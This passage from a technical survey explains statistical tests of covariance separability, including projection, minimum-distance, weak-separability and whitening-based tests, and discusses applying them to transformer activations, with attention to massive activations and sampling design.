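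The test cannot detect every departure from separability, whatever directions are chosen, because G depends only on variances along patterns and ignores correlations between them. Suppose X₁₁, X₁₂, X₂₁ and X₂₂ have variances 4, 2, 2 and 1, and the only nonzero correlation is 0.9, between X₁₂ and X₂₁. Both partial traces are then diagonal, with entries 6 and 3, and tr(C) is 9. The predicted variances are 36/9, 18/9, 18/9 and 9/9. These equal the true variances, so every gap is zero even though the covariance is not separable. A separable covariance that correlates X₁₂ with X₂₁ must have a nonzero A₁₂, which would also correlate X₁₁ with X₂₁. With 50 texts, the likelihood-ratio statistic would be about 83, well above its 5% cutoff of 11.07.

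Aston and colleagues also propose a statistic without this blind spot, the sum of squared differences between corresponding entries of S and Â ⊗ B̂. It requires computing every entry of S, but not storing them all at once.

They calibrate these statistics with a parametric and an empirical bootstrap. The parametric bootstrap simulates arrays with covariance Â ⊗ B̂ from an assumed distribution and recomputes the statistic each time. The empirical bootstrap assumes no distribution and draws N texts with replacement from the real sample.

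Resampling has a complication that simulation does not. The real texts may violate separability, and resampled texts then violate it too, so a statistic recomputed from them does not show what happens under the null. Aston and colleagues therefore subtract the observed gap from each resampled gap before squaring. They compare G with the distribution of

Σᵣₛ (g*ᵣₛ − gᵣₛ)²

where the star marks a value from a resampled dataset.

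### The minimum-distance test

Bagchi and Dette (2020), in *A test for separability in covariance operators of random surfaces*, remove the choice of directions by measuring how far the whole covariance is from a separable one. Minimizing ‖C − A ⊗ B‖² over both factors at once is awkward, so they fix A and minimize over B, which is a least-squares problem with an explicit solution:

D = ‖C‖² − ‖M‖²/‖A‖²,  Mⱼₗ = Σᵢₖ Aᵢₖ Cov(Xᵢⱼ, Xₖₗ)

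The best B is M/‖A‖². The remaining task is to find A. If C is separable, any weighted sum

Aᵢₖ = Σⱼₗ Δⱼₗ Cov(Xᵢⱼ, Xₖₗ)

is proportional to the true position factor, and the scale of A cancels in D. With all weights Δⱼₗ equal to one, A is the covariance matrix of each position's total over layers. The weights must not cancel, however. Equal weights would give A = 0 if the entries along the summed axis always added up to zero, as features do once an analyst has subtracted their mean.

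With this A, D is zero exactly when C is separable. When C is not separable, its value depends on the weights. In the example where the projection test fails, D is about 9.2 with equal weights, but it would be 6.5 with weight only on the diagonal of Δ, which amounts to using the partial trace. For comparison, ‖C‖² is 31.5. D is therefore more useful as a test statistic than as an effect size.

The analyst estimates D by replacing C with S, but doesn't have to store S. For example,

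‖S‖² = (1/N²) Σₙ Σₘ ⟨Rₙ, Rₘ⟩²

where ⟨Rₙ, Rₘ⟩ is the sum of the entrywise products of two deviation arrays. With 1,000 texts, this takes a million such products, while the covariance matrix of one GPT-2 layer-by-head-by-feature array of 9,216 entries × 9,216 entries would occupy 85 million cells for a single token.

### Why plain resampling loses power

An obvious bootstrap for this test would resample the texts, recompute the estimate D̂ as D*, and use N(D* − D̂) as the null distribution. Bagchi and Dette found that this has little power. They explain the failure by splitting the estimation error into two parts:

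D̂ − D = A₁ + A₂

A₁ collects terms that are quadratic in the sampling error S − C, and A₂ collects terms that are linear in it. The split of the first piece of D shows the pattern:

‖S‖² − ‖C‖² = ‖S − C‖² + 2⟨S − C, C⟩

A₁ contains the square and A₂ the cross term. If C is separable, the cross terms from the different pieces of D cancel, so A₂ is zero and the null distribution comes from A₁ alone. The bootstrap replaces C with S, which is almost never exactly separable. The cross terms then no longer cancel, and they widen the bootstrap distribution. This raises the cutoff, and raises it most when the data depart strongly from separability.

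The same thing happens with a single number. Take N observations with variance one and mean θ, and test whether θ is zero by checking whether Nx̄² is large, where x̄ is the sample mean. For a resampled mean x̄*,

x̄*² − x̄² = (x̄* − x̄)² + 2x̄(x̄* − x̄)

The squared term has the distribution that x̄² would have if θ were zero. The cross term adds noise in proportion to x̄. A correct 5% test rejects when √N|x̄| exceeds 1.96. Including the cross term raises this threshold to about 3.97, which reduces the power from 85% to 17% when √Nθ is 3.

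Bagchi and Dette fix the problem by computing only A₁ in each resampled dataset and taking the cutoff from N times that term. Aston and colleagues' recentering has the same effect, because subtracting before squaring leaves no cross term.

Bagchi and Dette also offer a version without resampling. It estimates the sampling covariance of the entries of S, simulates Gaussian errors with that covariance, and computes the limiting distribution of ND̂ from them. Neither version assumes that the data are Gaussian.

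### Simulated size and power

Bagchi and Dette compared the tests on arrays of 100 time points by 11 locations. In one set of simulations, the covariance between two entries at distance d and time lag h was

exp[−d²/(1 + h)^β] / (1 + h)

which is separable when β = 0 and has a stronger interaction as β increases. The table gives rejection rates in percent at a nominal 5% level, over 1,000 simulated datasets per setting. The minimum-distance tests use equal weights, and the projection test uses the empirical bootstrap. The heavy-tailed data follow a t distribution with five degrees of freedom.

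| Data | β | N | Minimum distance, bootstrap | Minimum distance, simulated limit | Projection, 2 directions per axis | Projection, 4 directions per axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 100 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Gaussian | 0.3 | 100 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 46.6 | 51.2 |
| Gaussian | 0.3 | 500 | 52.7 | 81.8 | 65.8 | 81.2 |
| Gaussian | 0.5 | 100 | 46.9 | 63.4 | 57.1 | 70.1 |
| Gaussian | 1 | 100 | 88.6 | 97.3 | 92.7 | 100 |
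| Heavy-tailed | 0 | 100 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Heavy-tailed | 0.3 | 100 | 13.4 | 31.3 | 15.7 | 29.3 |
| Heavy-tailed | 0.3 | 500 | 47.7 | 65.4 | 51.8 | 62.5 |

All the tests had roughly the right size, even though each array had more entries than there were samples. Across all the settings tested, including a second family of covariances and two other choices of weights, the repaired bootstrap rejected a true null between 1.8% and 5.8% of the time. The choice of weights made little difference to power.

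Heavy tails reduced power more than they affected size. In the second family, the repaired bootstrap's rejection rate for the same departure from separability was 29% with 100 Gaussian samples, 4% with 100 heavy-tailed samples and 53% with 500 heavy-tailed samples.

In Bagchi and Dette's simulations, the projection test with four directions per axis does better than the simulated-limit version in several settings and takes about as long, although they describe the simulated-limit version as the most powerful and most computationally demanding test. The repaired bootstrap is usually less powerful than either, but unlike the projection test, it can detect any departure from separability given enough data. The simulations don't test this advantage, because their covariances differ from separable ones in ways that the projections can detect.

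### Weak separability

Full separability often fails in practice. According to Masak and Panaretos, recent tests have shown it to be clearly violated in many datasets that earlier analysts had modelled as separable. A weaker property may still hold, and for some purposes it is enough. Lynch and Chen's weak separability keeps the strengths of the pattern combinations uᵣvₛᵀ uncorrelated but lets their variances ηᵣₛ take any values:

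C = Σᵣₛ ηᵣₛ (uᵣuᵣᵀ) ⊗ (vₛvₛᵀ)

An analyst can then find the principal components of the whole array one axis at a time. Lynch and Chen prove that if suitable patterns exist, they are the principal directions of the two partial traces, so the analyst doesn't need to search for them.

The test checks the correlations that the projection test ignores. For each text, the analyst computes the strengths χₙ,ᵣₛ = uᵣᵀRₙvₛ for the first P position patterns and K layer patterns. The statistic is the sum, over all pairs of different combinations, of

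[N^(−1/2) Σₙ χₙ,ᵣₛ χₙ,ᵣ′ₛ′]²

The patterns are estimates, so their errors change the null distribution when two combinations share a position pattern or a layer pattern. Lynch and Chen derive the corrected distribution, a weighted sum of chi-square variables, and approximate it by a rescaled chi-square with the same mean and variance. They also give an empirical bootstrap that subtracts the observed sums before squaring. They choose P and K by keeping enough patterns to explain 90% of the variance on each axis, and raise this threshold to 95% if the combinations together explain less than 90%.

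In one of their simulations, the variances ηᵣₛ had an exact product structure and a single pair of strengths was correlated. Every population gap was zero, so the projection test would have had nothing to detect. With 50 Gaussian samples and a correlation at half its largest possible value, the weak-separability test rejected 72% of the time with the chi-square approximation and 67% with the bootstrap. With heavy-tailed data, the rejection rates were 44% and 35%. Neither version rejected a true null more than 7.5% of the time in any setting.

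Lynch and Chen applied the test to magnetic recordings of brain activity from 61 people moving their right hand. For each person, they measured how closely oscillations in a region of the motor cortex and a region of the parietal lobe were synchronized across trials. This gave an array of synchrony values between 0 and 1, with frequencies from 8 to 50 Hz on one axis and times from 0.25 seconds before the start of the movement to 0.75 seconds after it on the other.

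With seven patterns per axis, the test did not reject weak separability (p = 0.53 with the chi-square approximation and 0.93 with the bootstrap). The projection test of full separability gave p = 0.00012 with its chi-square calibration but 0.08 with the empirical bootstrap. The chi-square calibration assumes Gaussian data, which is doubtful for values confined between 0 and 1, so the evidence against full separability is weaker than the smaller p-value suggests. The support for weak separability is also limited, because data from 61 people provide little information about 1,176 pairs of pattern combinations.

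## Tests for arrays with more entries than samples

The likelihood-ratio test for a separable covariance needs more texts than the array has entries. The projection test avoids this limit by examining only a few directions. Sung and Hoff (2026, *Testing Separability of High-Dimensional Covariance Matrices*) and Masak and colleagues independently found a way to use all directions with far fewer texts. They whiten the data with the best-fitting separable covariance, then test whether the result is spherical, meaning it has the same variance in every direction.

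### The core covariance

Sung and Hoff write every covariance matrix Σ as

Σ = K^(1/2) C K^(1/2)

K is the separable covariance that the flip-flop algorithm estimates, and C is the core covariance, which is the identity exactly when Σ is separable.

Only some covariance matrices can be cores. Let Y be a whitened array with mean zero and covariance C. Whitening has already removed A and B, so the best separable fit to Y is the identity, and the flip-flop equations become

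E[YYᵀ] = q I,  E[YᵀY] = p I

In the true core, the covariance between positions is the identity when averaged over layers, and the covariance between layers is the identity when averaged over positions. Taking the trace of either average shows that the true core's eigenvalues average one, as do those of the sample core.

Any spread among the eigenvalues therefore indicates non-separability, because equal eigenvalues would all be one. In the earlier example with two positions and two features, the core's variances of 1.83 and 0.17 form a checkerboard, so every row and column averages one.

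### Three statistics

Sung and Hoff propose three test statistics. Each depends only on the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the sample core Ĉ, which is the covariance of the whitened texts Yₙ.

The first statistic is the largest eigenvalue, T₁ = λ₁. The eigenvalues of the true core average one, so the largest is at least one, and it equals one only if Σ is separable.

The second is an extended likelihood ratio. It adds the average eigenvalue, one, to each eigenvalue before taking logs, so it stays finite even when some eigenvalues are zero:

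T₂ = pq log(pq) − Σⱼ log(1 + λⱼ)

The third uses the squared Frobenius norm ‖Ĉ‖², the sum of the squared entries of Ĉ:

T₃ = ‖Ĉ‖²/pq − 1

Since ‖Ĉ‖² is also the sum of the squared eigenvalues, and the eigenvalues average one,

T₃ = (1/pq) Σⱼ λⱼ² − 1 = (1/pq) Σⱼ (λⱼ − 1)²

T₃ is the variance of the whitened eigenvalues. Masak and colleagues obtain the same statistic from three classical tests of sphericity, by John, by Nagao, and by Ledoit and Wolf. John's test checks whether a covariance is proportional to the identity, while the other two check whether it equals the identity. Whitening fixes the overall scale, which removes this difference, so the three statistics agree apart from a constant. Masak and colleagues call this the elliptical test.

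T₃ is also an approximation to the likelihood-ratio statistic T. Near λ = 1, λ − log λ − 1 is approximately (λ − 1)²/2, so

T ≈ (Npq/2) T₃

In the two-by-two example with variances of 0.65 and 0.55 and 50 texts, the likelihood-ratio statistic and the approximation are both about 0.7. With variances of 1.1 and 0.1, the statistic is 119 but the approximation is only 69, because the likelihood ratio gives extra weight to eigenvalues near zero.

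As in the minimum-distance test, an analyst can work with pairs of texts and never has to form the full covariance matrix:

T₃ = (1/(N²pq)) Σₙ Σₘ ⟨Yₙ, Yₘ⟩² − 1

### Monte Carlo calibration

The sample core Ĉ can be far from the identity even when the true core is the identity. Sung and Hoff show that if Σ is separable and the array grows along with the number of texts, the eigenvalues of Ĉ follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the sample covariance of pure noise. With as many texts as entries, the eigenvalues range from about 0 to 4. T₃ is then close to pq/N, which is 1 here, rather than to 0.

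Both papers therefore recommend taking the cutoffs from simulated arrays of standard normal numbers, as in the exact version of the likelihood-ratio test. Each simulated dataset gets its own separable fit and whitening. Masak and colleagues suggest M = 999 simulated datasets. To get the p-value, the analyst counts the simulated statistics at least as large as the observed one, adds one, and divides by M + 1.

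If the analyst subtracts the average array from the real data, the simulated data need the same treatment.

As with the likelihood ratio, one set of simulations works for every separable covariance, so the analyst can store the cutoffs in a table. This holds for any statistic based on the eigenvalues of Ĉ, because changing A or B only rotates the rows and columns of the whitened arrays, and rotations don't change eigenvalues. It doesn't hold for the projection test, because the partial traces it uses rotate with the data but don't transform correspondingly under other changes, such as rescaling one position.

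The tests need only enough texts for a unique separable fit, which is ⌊p/q + q/p⌋ + 2 for a p × q array with a known mean. For example, an array with 128 positions on one axis and the 144 layer–head pairs of the smallest GPT-2 on the other has 18,432 entries, but the test can be computed with four texts if the mean is known and five if it isn't. With so few texts, the test may not be powerful. Merging axes, as done here with layers and heads, is one of Sung and Hoff's suggestions for arrays with more than two axes.

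Sung and Hoff also derive a large-sample approximation for T₁ based on the Tracy–Widom distribution, which describes the largest eigenvalue of a random matrix. The approximation converges slowly. At a nominal 5% level, the simplest version of the test rejected a true null 2.2% of the time with 1,600 samples of 20 × 20 arrays, and 4.6% with 25,600 samples of 80 × 80 arrays. The standard approximations for T₂ and T₃ come from ordinary sphericity tests and are also inaccurate, because whitening shifts the null distributions toward smaller values.

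### The size of the departure

To measure how far a covariance is from separable, Masak and colleagues use an index based on a decomposition that resembles the singular value decomposition of a matrix. Any covariance can be written as

Σ = σ₁ A₁ ⊗ B₁ + σ₂ A₂ ⊗ B₂ + …

where the Aᵣ are orthogonal to one another and have Frobenius norm one, the same is true of the Bᵣ, and σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. The covariance is separable exactly when only the first term is nonzero. For covariances with at most two terms, the rank-two non-separability index is

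ρ = σ₂ / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

ρ is 0 for a separable covariance and reaches its maximum of 1/√2, about 0.71, when the two terms are equally strong. In the two-by-two example with variances of 1.1 and 0.1, σ₁ is 1.2 and σ₂ is 1, so ρ is 0.64. With variances of 0.65 and 0.55, ρ is 0.08.

The index depends on the scale of each row and column, which is a weakness when testing activations. Multiplying every activation at position 1 by ten lowers ρ in the first example from 0.64 to about 0.01, but this rescaling can't bring a non-separable covariance any closer to factoring, and it doesn't change the eigenvalues of the core.

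The variance of the true core's eigenvalues, v, avoids this problem. In the first example, it is 0.69 both before and after the rescaling. T₃ overestimates v because sampling noise also spreads out the eigenvalues. But a step in Masak and colleagues' consistency proof shows that T₃ − pq/N approaches v as the array and the number of texts grow together, if the data don't have heavy tails. An analyst can report T₃ − pq/N as an effect size even with fewer texts than entries.

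### Spread-out and concentrated departures

T₂ and T₃ add up contributions from all the eigenvalues, so they best detect departures that affect many directions slightly. T₁ best detects departures concentrated in one or a few directions.

Masak and colleagues prove that the power of the elliptical test approaches one as N and pq grow in proportion, provided that the sum of the squared differences between the entries of Σ and K grows at least as fast as pq. Their proof assumes that the separable fit converges to K even when separability is false, which they support with simulations but don't prove.

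Sung and Hoff analyse T₁ for concentrated departures, in which r eigenvalues of the core are 1 + c times the others, and the others are all equal. The power of T₁ approaches one if c is above √(pq/N). Below this threshold, T₁ has the same limiting distribution as under the null, after suitable centring. The threshold is 0.71 when there are half as many entries as texts, and 2 when there are four times as many.

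Sung and Hoff conjecture that T₂ and T₃ are also consistent wherever T₁ is, but a rough calculation suggests that T₃ is not. When the null is true and the array is large, NT₃ has a standard deviation of about 2. A departure from the null raises the mean of NT₃ by about Nv. With r large eigenvalues, v is about rc²/pq, so the increase is about rc²N/pq, which stays the same if N and pq grow in proportion. For r = 2, c = 1 and half as many entries as texts, the increase is about 4 and the power of T₃ is about 64%, however large the array is. The power of T₁ approaches one in the same situation.

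This calculation agrees fairly well with Sung and Hoff's simulations of T₃, all with half as many entries as texts and c = 0.5:

| Larger eigenvalues | Array | N | Simulated power | Power from the rough calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 × 16 | 640 | 11.8% | 13% |
| 2 | 24 × 20 | 960 | 12.3% | 13% |
| 6 | 36 × 6 | 432 | 40.1% | 44% |
| 6 | 60 × 10 | 1,200 | 38.0% | 44% |

For spread-out departures, v doesn't shrink as the array grows, so T₃ needs far fewer texts. It reaches 80% power with about 5/v texts, whatever the size of the array. If half of the core's eigenvalues are 1.2 and half are 0.8, v is 0.04 and about 125 texts are enough.

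In their main power simulations, Sung and Hoff found that T₂, T₃ and the likelihood ratio (where it exists) had much higher power than T₁, with T₃ slightly ahead. The projection test with one direction per axis generally had very low power. But these simulations don't show that T₃ is better for detecting concentrated departures. In one 16 × 32 example, the largest eigenvalue of the core was 3.9, but the next nine were also raised, to about 1.7, and roughly half of all the eigenvalues were above average, so the core combined a concentrated departure with a spread-out one. If an analyst suspects that one head behaves unusually at one position, it makes sense to compute both T₁ and T₃ and correct for running two tests.

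Masak and colleagues obtained similar results when they repeated part of this study. The elliptical test was as powerful as the likelihood ratio test when there were more samples than entries, and more powerful than the largest eigenvalue test. In a separate comparison on 10 × 10 arrays, they found that the projection test with one, two or three directions per axis had the right size but less power than their own tests.

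### Heavy tails and the angular test

The simulated cutoffs are exact only if the analyst simulates from the right distribution. Analysts usually simulate from a Gaussian, and the elliptical test is very sensitive to that choice.

To see why, write a whitened text as Y = RV, where R is its length and V is its direction. In an elliptical distribution, R and V are independent and all directions are equally likely under the null. The tails of the data affect only R. If the analyst whitens with the true factors, the null mean of the statistic is

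E[T₃] = −1/N + κ(pq + 2)/N,  κ = E[R⁴] / (pq(pq + 2))

The R⁴ comes from the terms of the double sum that pair a text with itself. κ is 1 for Gaussian data and 1.5 for a multivariate t distribution with eight degrees of freedom, which has moderately heavy tails. With 144 texts and a 12 × 12 array, the larger κ raises the mean from about 1.0 to 1.5, while the standard deviation under Gaussian data is at most a few hundredths. A test with Gaussian cutoffs would then almost always reject a separable covariance.

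Masak and colleagues' remedy is the angular test, which scales each whitened text to length one:

Uₙ = Yₙ/‖Yₙ‖,  T_A = (pq/N²) Σₙ Σₘ ⟨Uₙ, Uₘ⟩² − 1

Each pairing of a text with itself now contributes exactly one. If the whitening used the true factors, the null distribution of T_A would be the same for all elliptical distributions. But the analyst has to estimate the factors, and heavy tails make these estimates less accurate, so the null distribution still depends somewhat on the data's distribution.

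Scaling discards the lengths, which might reduce the test's power. It pulls the eigenvalues of the covariance closer together, but it keeps them in the same order, and unequal eigenvalues stay unequal. Masak and colleagues prove that the angular test, like the elliptical one, is consistent for spread-out departures, under slightly different assumptions.

Their simulations compared the two tests on square arrays with p = q = 5, 10, 20 and 50. The number of samples ranged from 0.1 to 4 times pq, with a minimum of four. For each array size, they generated 100 separable covariances and 1,000 non-separable ones with various values of ρ, and drew 100 datasets from each covariance. The data were either Gaussian or from a matrix-t distribution with 5, 8 or 12 degrees of freedom, but the cutoffs always came from Gaussian simulations.

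With Gaussian data, both tests rejected a true null about 5% of the time and had almost the same power. With matrix-t data, the elliptical test rejected separable covariances far too often, and more often as the tails got heavier. The angular test's rejection rate stayed close to 5%, though it was slightly too high with the heaviest tails and smallest samples.

Masak and colleagues attribute this excess to the estimated whitening factors. The tails of the matrix-t distribution may also contribute. Virta and Matsuda (2026) point out in *Asymptotic testing of covariance separability for matrix elliptical data* that this distribution isn't elliptical in the sense used above. Its tails don't come from a single random length, so scaling each text to length one can't remove their whole effect.

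Virta and Matsuda's own test covers a wider family that includes the matrix-t distribution. In terms of the whitened eigenvalues, their statistic is

N Σⱼ (g/λⱼ − 1)²

where g is the geometric mean of the eigenvalues. For large N, its null distribution is a weighted sum of two independent chi-square variables, and the analyst estimates the weights from the fourth moments of the whitened data. The test therefore needs no simulation. However, dividing by λⱼ is impossible when an eigenvalue is zero, so it needs more texts than entries, just as the likelihood-ratio test does.

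Simulations of the new test used 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 arrays with 100 to 3,200 samples. For Gaussian data and for matrix-t data with five or seven degrees of freedom, the test's size approached 5% as the sample grew, although the 5 × 5 arrays needed larger samples. The size did not reach 5% with three degrees of freedom, where the fourth moments are infinite and the theory doesn't apply. The Gaussian likelihood-ratio test had the right size only for Gaussian data. With enough Gaussian samples, the new test was as powerful as the likelihood-ratio test.

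For a small array and many texts, Virta and Matsuda's test has the advantage of being provably robust to heavy tails, at least for large samples. The angular test can handle much larger arrays, but the evidence for its robustness comes mainly from simulations.

### Speech recordings

Masak and colleagues applied the angular test to 219 recordings of 23 people saying the numbers one to ten in French, Italian, Portuguese, American Spanish or Iberian Spanish. They represented each recording both as a log-spectrogram, which gives the strength of 81 frequencies at 100 times, and as 12 mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which summarize the shape of the spectrum at each of 99 times. Separability would mean that the correlation between any two frequencies, or any two coefficients, is the same at every time.

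They tested each language separately in both representations:

| Language | Recordings | p, log-spectrograms (8,100 entries) | p, cepstral coefficients (1,188 entries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 60 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Italian | 50 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Portuguese | 25 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| American Spanish | 46 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Iberian Spanish | 38 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

In all ten tests, the observed statistic was larger than all 999 simulated ones. Every p-value is therefore 0.001, the smallest that 999 simulations can give, so the table doesn't show which language departs most from separability.

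Aston, Pigoli and Tavakoli had already rejected separability for the log-spectrograms with their projection test. But Masak and colleagues note that, for French, the test rejected separability only when it included enough directions beyond the leading ones. The angular test doesn't require the analyst to choose how many directions to keep. It also gives the same result for both representations, which makes that result less likely to be an artefact of how the recordings were processed.

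Two reasons for caution about the p-values remain. The number of recordings is only 0.3% to 5% of the number of entries in each array, whereas the simulations of heavy-tailed data went no lower than 10%, except when they used the minimum of four samples. The angular test's false rejection rate in this range is therefore uncertain, particularly since it was highest in small samples. The 219 recordings also come from only 23 speakers, so they probably violate the test's assumption of independence. Separability may well be false for these data, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from ten p-values of 0.001.

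## Applying a separability test to transformer activations

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a likelihood-ratio or bootstrap test of covariance separability on a language model's activations. Of the data that separability tests have been applied to, speech seems to be the closest to language models. The two papers that introduced whitening-based tests don't include a test on language model activations either. Masak and colleagues list images, brain signals, electricity loads and spectrograms among the data that naturally form matrices, but not neural network activations. An analyst running such a test therefore has to make several decisions without a precedent to follow.

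### One sample per document

The tests assume independent samples, but tokens from the same document are not independent. If n tokens have a pairwise correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent tokens. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 tokens are equivalent to 100/10.9, or about 9, independent tokens, and this number stays below 10 however long the document is.

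The loss is smaller for variances. If the activations are Gaussian, their squares have a correlation of only 0.01, so 100 tokens estimate a variance about as well as 50 independent ones would. Even so, the sampling noise in the covariance is about twice the level used to simulate the cutoffs, so for an array with 128 entries the test would reject a true null almost every time.

When the array has no position axis, as in a test of layer against feature, the safe choice is to take one token from each document. It is most tempting to count tokens as independent samples in this case, because every token supplies a complete array.

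Documents can also depend on one another, as paragraphs of one article do. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, allow for this in their confidence intervals by resampling whole articles. Generated prompts need similar care because prompts that share a template or a word tend to have similar activations. For one experiment, Delisle and Tan built 32,000 prompts from ten sentence templates, 40 subject words and 20 distractor words. Such a set contains far fewer than 32,000 independent samples.

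### Positions, means and directions

Each row of the array must refer to the same position in every document. In ordinary text this can be a fixed distance from the start, and in templated prompts it can be a fixed role, such as the subject of the sentence. Simpson and colleagues point out that a separable model also needs measurements at the same locations at every time point within a subject. A transformer meets this condition because it computes every feature at every position, so the analyst only has to exclude padding and documents that are too short.

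The analyst then subtracts each entry's average across documents. Subtracting one average vector from all positions isn't enough, because any remaining difference in the averages will look like covariance. If an entry has a variance of 1 and a leftover mean of 3, its apparent variance is 10.

Mixing different kinds of text causes a similar problem. If code and prose each have a separable covariance but their factors differ, the covariance of the mixture is generally not separable. A rejection on mixed text may therefore reflect only the mixture, so it makes sense to test each kind of text separately, as Masak and colleagues did with languages.

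A residual stream has hundreds or thousands of features, so the analyst will usually project it onto a few directions. If the full covariance is A ⊗ B and the analyst applies the same projection W at every position, the projected covariance is A ⊗ WBWᵀ, which is still separable. A rejection after projection is therefore evidence against separability of the full array. If the test does not reject, the full array may still be non-separable, because the test does not cover the directions left out.

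The directions should come from documents that the test doesn't use. Principal components computed from the test documents partly fit the noise in those documents. The simulated null arrays don't include this fitting step, so the cutoffs computed from them would be incorrect.

### Shared coordinates

A separable covariance stays separable after a change of basis along a whole axis. Multiplying the position axis by a matrix P and the feature axis by a matrix Q turns A ⊗ B into PAPᵀ ⊗ QBQᵀ. If P and Q are invertible, the whitened eigenvalues don't change either.

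A different change of basis for each head can destroy separability. Suppose two heads are independent, and each has two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 1. The covariance across heads and features is then separable. Swapping the two features in the second head only gives feature 1 a variance of 4 in the first head and 1 in the second, while feature 2 has the reverse. No product of a head factor and a feature factor can reproduce these variances.

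Raw head outputs have this problem. Only the product WₒWᵥ affects what a head adds to the residual stream, so rotating a head's 64 output coordinates and undoing the rotation in Wₒ leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Feature 5 of one head has no particular relation to feature 5 of another. The result of a separability test across raw head outputs would therefore depend on these arbitrary coordinates.

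The heads' contributions to the residual stream share a basis because the network adds them together, but exact separability between head and feature is implausible. In the smallest GPT-2, each head's contribution varies in at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, and separability would require all heads to use the same 64. Rejecting separability might only confirm that different heads write to different subspaces. Testing position against feature within a single head avoids this problem, and the test can use the head's raw outputs because their basis is the same at every position.

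Head numbers are arbitrary too. Reordering the heads within a layer doesn't change the network's output, but it can change whether a layer-by-head covariance is separable. Reordering a merged layer-and-head axis doesn't affect separability, so an analyst can merge the two and test whether the covariance is separable between the merged axis and position.

The residual stream again supplies a shared basis across layers. Most activations also share a basis across positions, because the network applies the same weights to every token. Queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its attention weights, are an exception in many current models. Rotary position embeddings rotate them by an angle that depends on the position, so the analyst should record them before the rotation.

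### Massive activations

Massive activations are extremely large values in a few dimensions of the residual stream at a few tokens. Delisle and Tan measured their effect in the middle layers of ten language models. The first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most, accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

Much of this can come from the first token of each text. The table gives PC1's share of the variance, in percent, after Delisle and Tan removed certain tokens and recomputed the component:

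| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5 | 66.7 | 14.9 |

Skipping the first position therefore solves most of the problem in GPT-2 but barely helps in Qwen. Its effect also depends on how the analyst prepares the text. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama without its usual beginning-of-text token, PC1 still accounted for 91% of the variance after they skipped the first position.

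In some models, these shares overstate the difficulty for a separability test because they include differences in average activation between positions, which the analyst subtracts. Another of their experiments gives an idea of how much would remain. Replacing the PC1 coefficient with its overall average raised GPT-2's prediction loss from 3.93 to 4.73, but replacing it with the average for the same position left the loss at 3.93. In Qwen, the loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 with the overall average and to 4.44 with the position average. PC1 evidently carries information in Qwen that differs between documents, and subtracting position averages won't remove it.

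Large values that occur in only some documents make covariance estimates unreliable, because covariance depends on squares and products. Suppose an activation has a standard deviation of 1 in 99% of documents and 100 in the rest. The rare documents supply 99% of its variance, but a sample of 2,000 documents contains only about 20 of them. The standard error of the variance estimate is therefore about 38% of the true variance, compared with 3% for Gaussian data.

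Gaussian cutoffs also fail, even with a large sample. With these cutoffs, an array of 128 entries and 2,000 documents, the elliptical test would reject a separable covariance about 95% of the time even if the data followed a multivariate t distribution with 44 degrees of freedom, which is nearly Gaussian.

The angular test handles this kind of tail well because it rescales each whitened document to length one. But a massive activation affects only one or two of a document's entries. If one whitened entry is 50 and the other 127 are about 1, the large entry still accounts for 95% of the squared length after rescaling. The simulations that support the angular test don't cover this case, so the analyst should check the test's size on simulated separable data with similar outliers.

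Removing the outliers before the test is probably safer. Deleting individual tokens would leave missing entries in the array, and deleting whole documents can discard much of the data. About 2.9% of tokens in Pythia-1.4B have very large norms, so if the rate is the same at each of eight chosen positions, deleting every document with an outlier at any of them would remove up to 23% of documents. Dividing each token's vector by its length keeps all the documents but changes the hypothesis being tested, because the scaling differs from token to token.

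A better option is to remove PC1 from every position, using a direction estimated on other documents. This applies the same linear map to the features at every position, so it can't make a separable covariance non-separable. It leaves any non-separability in PC1 itself untested, which the analyst should report.

Massive activations also make separability between layer and feature doubtful. Under a separable covariance, the first principal component would explain the same share of the variance at every layer. In Pythia-160M, its share was 5% in the token embeddings, 93% after layer 3 and 45% after layer 10. In three untrained copies of the network, it stayed at about 4% to 5% throughout. These figures pool all positions and remove only the overall mean, so they are not a test of separability, but changes this large are hard to reconcile with it.

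### The doubling experiment

One of Delisle and Tan's experiments amounts to a controlled violation of separability, although they designed it for another purpose. They trained crosscoders, which use one set of feature strengths for several inputs, on two copies of the layer-12 activations of Pythia-1.4B. They kept the copies identical in one condition and doubled the PC1 component of the second copy in the other.

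When the two copies are identical, the covariance across copy and feature is exactly separable. Doubling the second copy along PC1 gives it four times the first copy's variance in that direction, while the two copies still have equal variance in every perpendicular direction. The covariance is then no longer separable, because separability requires the same variance ratio in all directions.

The crosscoders failed to reconstruct 37% of the variance outside PC1 before the doubling and 45% after it, even though the doubling didn't change the activations outside PC1. Non-separability could explain the increase, but so could the extra weight that the doubling gave PC1 in the training objective.

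A more serious failure in both conditions was that few features recurred across training runs. Delisle and Tan trained each crosscoder from three random starting points and compared the 50 most important features. With identical copies, an average of 2.7% of these features recurred in another run, and after the doubling, 3.7% did. When they kept PC1 out of the crosscoder's reconstruction and added it back separately, the figures rose to 91% and 83%. A dominant direction can therefore make features irreproducible even when the covariance is separable, so passing a separability test would not rule out this problem.

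### A design with 8 positions and 16 directions

A test of position against feature at a single layer avoids most of these problems. One reasonable procedure is:

1. Choose the layer, eight positions after the first, and a minimum document length before looking at any results.
2. Collect 2,500 unrelated documents of the same kind and set 500 aside.
3. Subtract each position's average from those 500 documents, pool the positions, and find the principal components. Keep components 2 to 17 if the first reflects massive activations, and 1 to 16 otherwise.
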